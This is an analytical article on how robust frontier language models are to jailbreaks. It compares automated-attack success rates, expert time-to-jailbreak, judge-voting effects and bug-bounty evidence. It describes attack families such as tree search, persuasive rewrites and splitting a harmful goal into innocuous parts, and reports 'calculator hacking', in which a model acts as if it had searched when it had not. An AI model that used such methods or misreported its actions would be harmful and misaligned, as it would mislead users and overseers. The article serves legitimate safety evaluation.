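Developers are tempted to publish the results that make their models look robust. Before measuring the final version, they can also fix the jailbreaks their testers found. The fixes are useful, but the final score then partly reflects attacks the developer already knew about.

Bug bounties and organised red-teaming reduce this bias because the organiser can record every attempt, including the failures. That is why Gray Swan's exercise on GPT-5 could produce a success rate. Posts on X don't report the total number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

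### From small tests to deployment

A developer tests a model on thousands of requests and then releases it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They gave each request an "elicitation probability", which is the share of repeated answers that show the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers n requests once each, the chance of at least one such answer is:

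1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each request. A few dangerous requests can account for most of the risk. If 9,999 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and one request has a chance of one half, the average refusal rate is 99.995 per cent, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is just over 50 per cent, almost all of it from that one request.

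Jones and colleagues took the ten highest probabilities in their test and converted each to a score, −log(−log p). They found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they extended the line to predict how bad the worst requests would be in a larger sample.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin for safety decisions, but such forecasts are much better than assuming that a failure absent from the test will never happen.

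Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that signalled harmful content. Their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 per cent of the time. They studied only attackers who do not adapt, and warned that real attackers might.

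Angell and colleagues addressed the use of a single sentence as a stand-in. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often, and sampled answers from it. They weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, each instance counts as a thousandth of one. This "importance sampling" matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

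They used these estimates to predict the risk from untested requests. After measuring 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests, they could closely predict the chance that at least one of the rest exceeded a given level of risk. But the method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed flagship. The experiments also covered only small models and single questions.

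Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method for estimating the probability of rare bad behaviour from a model's answers alone. They tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models. They start with randomly generated prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, and search for similar prompts that produce worse. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second and one in ten of those passes the third, behaviour at the third threshold has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

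So far Eshra and colleagues have measured only overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not otherwise harmful. The probabilities they found changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, so they describe the results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often people will see the behaviour. Refusal rates also depend on the prompts used, so they do not show how often a model will refuse in practice.

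OpenAI has tried to solve that problem by using real conversations, a method it introduced in June in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that they take conversations users had with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Graders count the unwanted replies to produce a forecast, which OpenAI compares with the rate in real use after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

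Of the 13 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12. Hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards did so for seven, hardly better than chance. This is OpenAI's own evidence that a better score on hard prompts can be a poor guide to what users will see.

The forecasts had large errors too. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

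They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. The chance of it appearing at least once would be about 10 per cent. The simulation is also a poor test of launch-day jailbreaks, because its conversations come from people using an earlier model and do not include attacks that jailbreakers will invent for the new one.

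## What do independent tests find when attempts or hours are counted?

Independent testers who count attempts find that automated attacks on Anthropic's recent models succeed in about 3 to 8 per cent of cases. The UK AI Security Institute measures hours of expert work, and its testers have jailbroken one model in ten minutes and others in six or seven hours. These results are closer to the failure rates in the system cards than to the jailbreakers' suggestion that safeguards barely work. They also imply that someone will very likely jailbreak a new model within days of its release.

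### How the Italian study worked

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and counts the failed attempts that launch-day announcements leave out. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, which is not affiliated with Anthropic. The lab develops HackAgent, the open-source software that ran the attacks, so it has some interest in showing that the software works.

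The test set contains 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. Franco attacked them with four families of methods, all from published academic papers:

| Attack family | How it works | Most prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | An attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest over three rounds | 36 |
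| Iterative rewriting | An attacker model reads each refusal and rewrites the request | 96 |
| Persuasion | An attacker model rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority | 1 |
| Fixed templates | Software disguises the request in one of six standard ways | 1 per template |

The figures for tree search and iterative rewriting are upper limits based on Franco's settings. An "attempt" in this study is one request attacked with one method or template, however many prompts that takes, so it is a bigger unit than an attempt in a bug bounty, which may be a single message.

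The attacker was an open-weight model that no longer refused harmful requests, so its own refusals could not weaken the attacks. A scoring model flagged apparent successes as the attacks ran. Five judge models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, then graded every flagged answer. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful.

### How often the attacks succeeded

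| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only the tree search and persuasion rows, and the last row, which combines them, allow a fair comparison of all three models. In those rows, each model faced the same 15,652 attempts, two for each request. Franco ran iterative rewriting on only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, and dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

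Fixed templates have almost stopped working. They succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8. Each request was tried with six templates, so at least one template may have worked on up to 1 per cent of requests. Many of the prompts that people share online are templates of this general kind, and a developer can train a model to recognise them.

The combined rate understates what an attacker with both methods could do, because it averages a stronger method with a weaker one. On Fable 5, tree search alone broke 5.02 per cent of requests, and the two methods together broke at most 5.44 per cent, which assumes persuasion broke entirely different requests. The same calculation gives between 8.5 and 11.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, and between 8.8 and 16.4 per cent for Fable 5.1.

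Rates of this size make launch-day breaks unsurprising. If an attacker runs tree search on 20 requests, each with the average chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 64 per cent with Fable 5 and 84 per cent with Fable 5.1. More than half of the successes Franco recorded for tree search on these two models came in the first of the three rounds.

The three models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. The two methods succeeded in 26.7 per cent of attempts about phishing and ransomware and 21.9 per cent of those about exploit development. With Fable 5, they succeeded in 21.7 per cent of attempts to obtain misinformation. Fable 5.1 failed most often on psychological manipulation, at 45.6 per cent, followed by white-collar crime at 31.7 per cent.

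Across all cybersecurity topics, the attacks succeeded in 9.24 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.28 per cent against Fable 5 and 1.17 per cent against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's strictest classifiers on the two Fable models cover this area. They don't cover many of the subjects on which Fable 5.1 failed most often, so its overall failure rate mostly reflects its training.

### Unanswered requests and a new attacker

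Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44 per cent of the attempts in the comparison, compared with 24 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. An empty response can never count as harmful. When Franco excluded these attempts, the success rates became:

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

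Under tree search, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to tree search came from declining to engage. The models still differ in their resistance to persuasion, which is about 14 times as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

The adjusted rates measure how a model behaves once it replies, but the unadjusted rates better measure the protection users encountered. An attacker who gets an empty response has failed, and a system card would count that response as a pass. The excluded requests are probably not a random sample. If the safeguards stopped the most blatant requests, little can be inferred from the rest about how Fable 5 would have responded to them.

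Franco does not explain the empty responses, but classifier blocking is one likely cause. Cybersecurity requests make up only about 9 per cent of the total, so even if all of them had come back empty, they would account for about a fifth of the empty responses. The biology and chemistry classifiers, or other refusals by the service, must have produced many of the others.

Other independent testers have counted Fable 5's refusals in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares models' abilities, counted answers that came from Opus 4.8 as part of Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included such answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. A cautious classifier that makes Fable 5 refuse more often can lower its scores in ability tests and raise them in safety tests.

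Franco also attacked the models with different versions of Alibaba's Qwen, using one for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one for Fable 5.1 some months later. If the newer version is a better attacker, the comparison with Fable 5 makes Fable 5.1 look less robust than it is.

Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker explains only part of the gap. A stronger attacker should do better with every method, but the gap is far wider for persuasion than for tree search. It should also do better on every subject, yet tree search on child-safety requests succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 10.2 per cent against Fable 5. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

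Franco overstates the first reason. He writes that, among answered attempts, the gap under tree search is "exactly zero", but his own results show rates of 12.07 and 9.74 per cent. A better writer might also help most with persuasion, which allows only one try, while tree search lets a weaker attacker learn from its mistakes. Franco accepts that the size of the gap is uncertain and defends only its direction. He has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

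Franco's study also omits the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai and the monitoring that can lead to a ban. He expects that these would lower the success rates.

The results for Fable 5 describe a version that few people used. Franco published his first results in June 2026, when customers had access to the model for only about three days. Unless the lab had other access, it must have run the attacks in those days, which makes this close to a launch-day test with a proper count of failures. Anthropic has since added a cybersecurity classifier and, on 7 August, updated its biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, so Fable 5 may now answer more requests than the version Franco attacked.

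### How the judges changed the headline

The headline result in Franco's June version was that tree search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5 per cent of requests. The figure in the later version is 8.5 per cent. Both versions use the same attacks and number of attempts, but Franco replaced the judges. In June he used three and counted a jailbreak when two of them agreed.

One of the June judges had confirmed 99 to 100 per cent of the flagged answers, so an answer in effect needed only one more vote. The new panel has an outlier in the opposite direction. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20 per cent of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges rated between 58 and 67 per cent harmful. A jailbreak therefore usually needs the votes of all four other judges.

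Franco kept each judge's verdict, so readers can see how the results depend on the rule. The table covers tree search and persuasion combined, and the June row combines the counts he gave for the two methods.

| Rule for counting a jailbreak | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three June judges | 7.59% | 3.32% | Not tested |
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
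| At least three of five | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The strictest and most lenient rules give rates for Opus 4.8 that differ by a factor of almost eight on the same answers. With 15,652 attempts, sampling error is much smaller, at less than half a percentage point either way on any of the combined rates.

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every voting rule, which is the study's firmest result. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are required. Franco writes that requiring a unanimous vote cuts every model's rate by a similar factor, but it cuts Opus 4.8's rate by a factor of about four and Fable 5.1's by only two. The judges agreed more about Fable 5.1's failures, which suggests that its harmful answers were more clearly harmful.

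Switching to the new judges raised some results and lowered others. The count for iterative rewriting against Fable 5 rose from 162 jailbreaks to 177. For tree search against Opus 4.8, the rate on child-safety requests fell from 27.6 to 18.6 per cent, while the count on cybersecurity requests stayed at 83 jailbreaks. Changing only the judges can therefore shift the headline figure for one category by a third.

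Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small random sample of answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with what looked like a refusal and then provided much of what the user had asked for. A judge who read only the opening lines would have marked these as safe.

The panel saw only the answers that the scoring model had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. In the tree search on Fable 5.1, the attacker scored its own results, replacing the scoring model used in the rest of the test. Franco therefore treats all his rates as lower bounds.

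### What Anthropic reported about Fable 5.1

Anthropic's own tests also show Fable 5.1 doing worse than Fable 5 in some respects. In the Fable 5.1 card, published on 1 September, Anthropic calls the model's safety results "mixed" compared with those of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The table below converts Anthropic's percentages of harmless or appropriate answers into failure rates and lists them beside Franco's.

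| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single harmful requests, API, no system prompt | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Anthropic: single harmful requests, claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Anthropic: child-safety conversations, API, no system prompt | 12% (± 5) | 16% (± 6) |
| Franco: persuasion | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Franco: tree search | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Both Anthropic and Franco found that the newer model fails more often on harmful requests through the API. Its failure rate was about 1.7 times the older model's in Anthropic's test and three times in Franco's combined results. The attacker changed in Franco's study, but that cannot explain the increase Anthropic found with single requests, because those used no attacker.

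Anthropic and Franco also describe a similar weakness. Anthropic's policy experts thought Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic or historical exercise. Franco found that one persuasive rewrite was almost as effective against Fable 5.1 as a full tree search. Anthropic also saw the model refuse an explicit request and then go on to give practical detail, as Franco did when he read its answers.

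Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Claude Opus 5, the flagship it released in July, to requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Franco's worst results were instead on manipulation, white-collar crime, graphic violence and insults. The two used different prompts, and Anthropic says it grades its own test conservatively, so many answers that discouraged drug use counted as failures because of the detail they included.

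Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 score almost the same on claude.ai. The system prompt on that site cuts the failure rate to a small fraction of the API rate, which gives some idea of how much Franco's results might change there. But the claude.ai figure is not very stable. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a score of 98.51 per cent harmless answers in June and 99.54 per cent in September, citing routine updates to its evaluations. That revision is a hundred times the difference between the two models.

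Fable 5 gave harmful answers more often in Anthropic's test with no attacker (3.06 per cent) than in Franco's test with two kinds of attack (2.72 per cent). Differences in method partly explain this. Anthropic graded more strictly and switched off the safeguards it uses in production, while Franco required four votes and many of his requests got no answer. Still, the result counts against the suspicion that the true failure rate is much higher than Anthropic's card reports. The card's API column gives a roughly correct idea of how often Fable 5 fails.

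Fable 5.1 improved on some measures. It refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's API test and 0.34 per cent of them on claude.ai, down from 0.59 per cent for Fable 5. Anthropic may have accepted a few more harmful answers in exchange for fewer mistaken refusals, though it does not say so. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5 against its automated attacker. Franco's jailbreak rate for cybersecurity rose from 0.28 to 1.17 per cent, but Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of the extra jailbreaks may be answers that its policy permits.

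### Hours of expert work

Automated attacks show how often known methods succeed. The UK AI Security Institute times its experts as they build jailbreaks to find out how hard it is to invent new methods. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute did not name the models. Davies gives times of ten minutes and seven hours over a six-month period, a factor of 42, so he is probably describing the same pair.

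GPT-5.5 is the only named OpenAI model with a published time to jailbreak. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. A configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming how well the final version held up.

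| Model | Date | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | By late 2025 | 10 minutes | Jailbroken |
| Unnamed model, six months newer | By late 2025 | 7 hours | Jailbroken |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for cyber requests |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | A few hours | Answers to single cyber questions |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | About two days | Some multi-step cyber attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

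The times suggest a large improvement during 2025 and no clear trend since. But they are hard to compare, as the institute warned in the case of Fable 5. Its testers also get better with practice, and a developer may tell them how its safeguards work, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If the testers have become faster, six hours against GPT-5.5 could mean stronger safeguards than seven hours did a year earlier.

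Public evidence from the US government's testers at CAISI is much more limited, because Anthropic reported their praise for Fable 5's safeguards but not their hours, number of attempts or methods.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It puts the difference in cost between the models at more than a hundredfold, which implies that the cheapest one to jailbreak cost less than about $140.

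A cost of $14,000 would deter most hobbyists, but it is small for a criminal group or a government. The true cost of a jailbreak may be much higher, since FAR.AI found none at that price.

Anthropic published counts from its own contractors for Fable 5.1, with the production safeguards switched on. Anthropic hired these testers and reported their results, so this is weaker evidence than a truly independent test:

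- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

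By the rule of three, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is consistent with a rate of up to one every 25 hours. If Trajectory Labs had been as quick as the UK institute was with GPT-5.5, finding one every six hours on average, the chance of finding none in 74 hours would be less than one in 100,000. Either Fable 5.1's safeguards are much harder to break than GPT-5.5's, or the institute's experts are much better at breaking safeguards, and no published test shows which.

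Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was a task its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into parts that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic does not treat these as failures, because its policy allows each separate request. Nobody would need to break a safeguard to copy the approach, so making the classifiers harder to jailbreak might not stop it. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help, but reports no test of this.

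### Bug bounties and open challenges

Invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. By its count, roughly 340 people sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels of forbidden questions, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak.

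The earlier claim about 3,000 hours was true, but in another 3,700 hours, challenge participants found what the invited testers had missed. This does not show that the earlier version would also have been broken, because it was a different system that refused far more harmless requests. Only about one participant in 85 reached the end, but that still meant four successes in a week.

The 2026 programmes have disclosed less about who took part. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

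Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks received, how many people took part or how many reports it confirmed at lower severity levels. Without those numbers, few known jailbreaks from the programme could mean strong safeguards or few participants. The February 2025 challenge is more useful evidence because Anthropic published its failures along with the counts.

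### Does robustness rise with each release?

The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak over several years. Fixed templates now almost never work on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, and the time the UK institute needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. But a new or more capable model is not automatically more resistant. Davies reports only a weak correlation between models' capability benchmark scores and their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). He attributes the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

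Results improve between some releases and worsen between others. Franco found a clear improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and a larger decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's September test of single harmful requests through the API, Fable 5 (June) scored 96.94 per cent, Opus 5 (July) 96.34 per cent and Fable 5.1 (September) 94.67 per cent. The scores certainly did not rise steadily, but the models belong to different product lines, so the decline is not a simple trend. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it described the model's results in this area as comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

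OpenAI's published results show jailbreak resistance improving for most of the period, although the company disclosed regressions during its work on the GPT-6.2 models. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a study like Franco's on its successive flagships, so the evidence of improvement comes mainly from the company's own tests.

The type of attack can change which model looks best. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models from several developers for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and found that the models ranked differently under single messages than under longer conversations. In Franco's study, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, at 8.52 and 8.75 per cent, but persuasion succeeded two and a half times as often against Fable 5.1. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would get much better protection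 on cybersecurity but worse protection against manipulation and fraud. Franco advises testing each new version, subject by subject, before relying on it.
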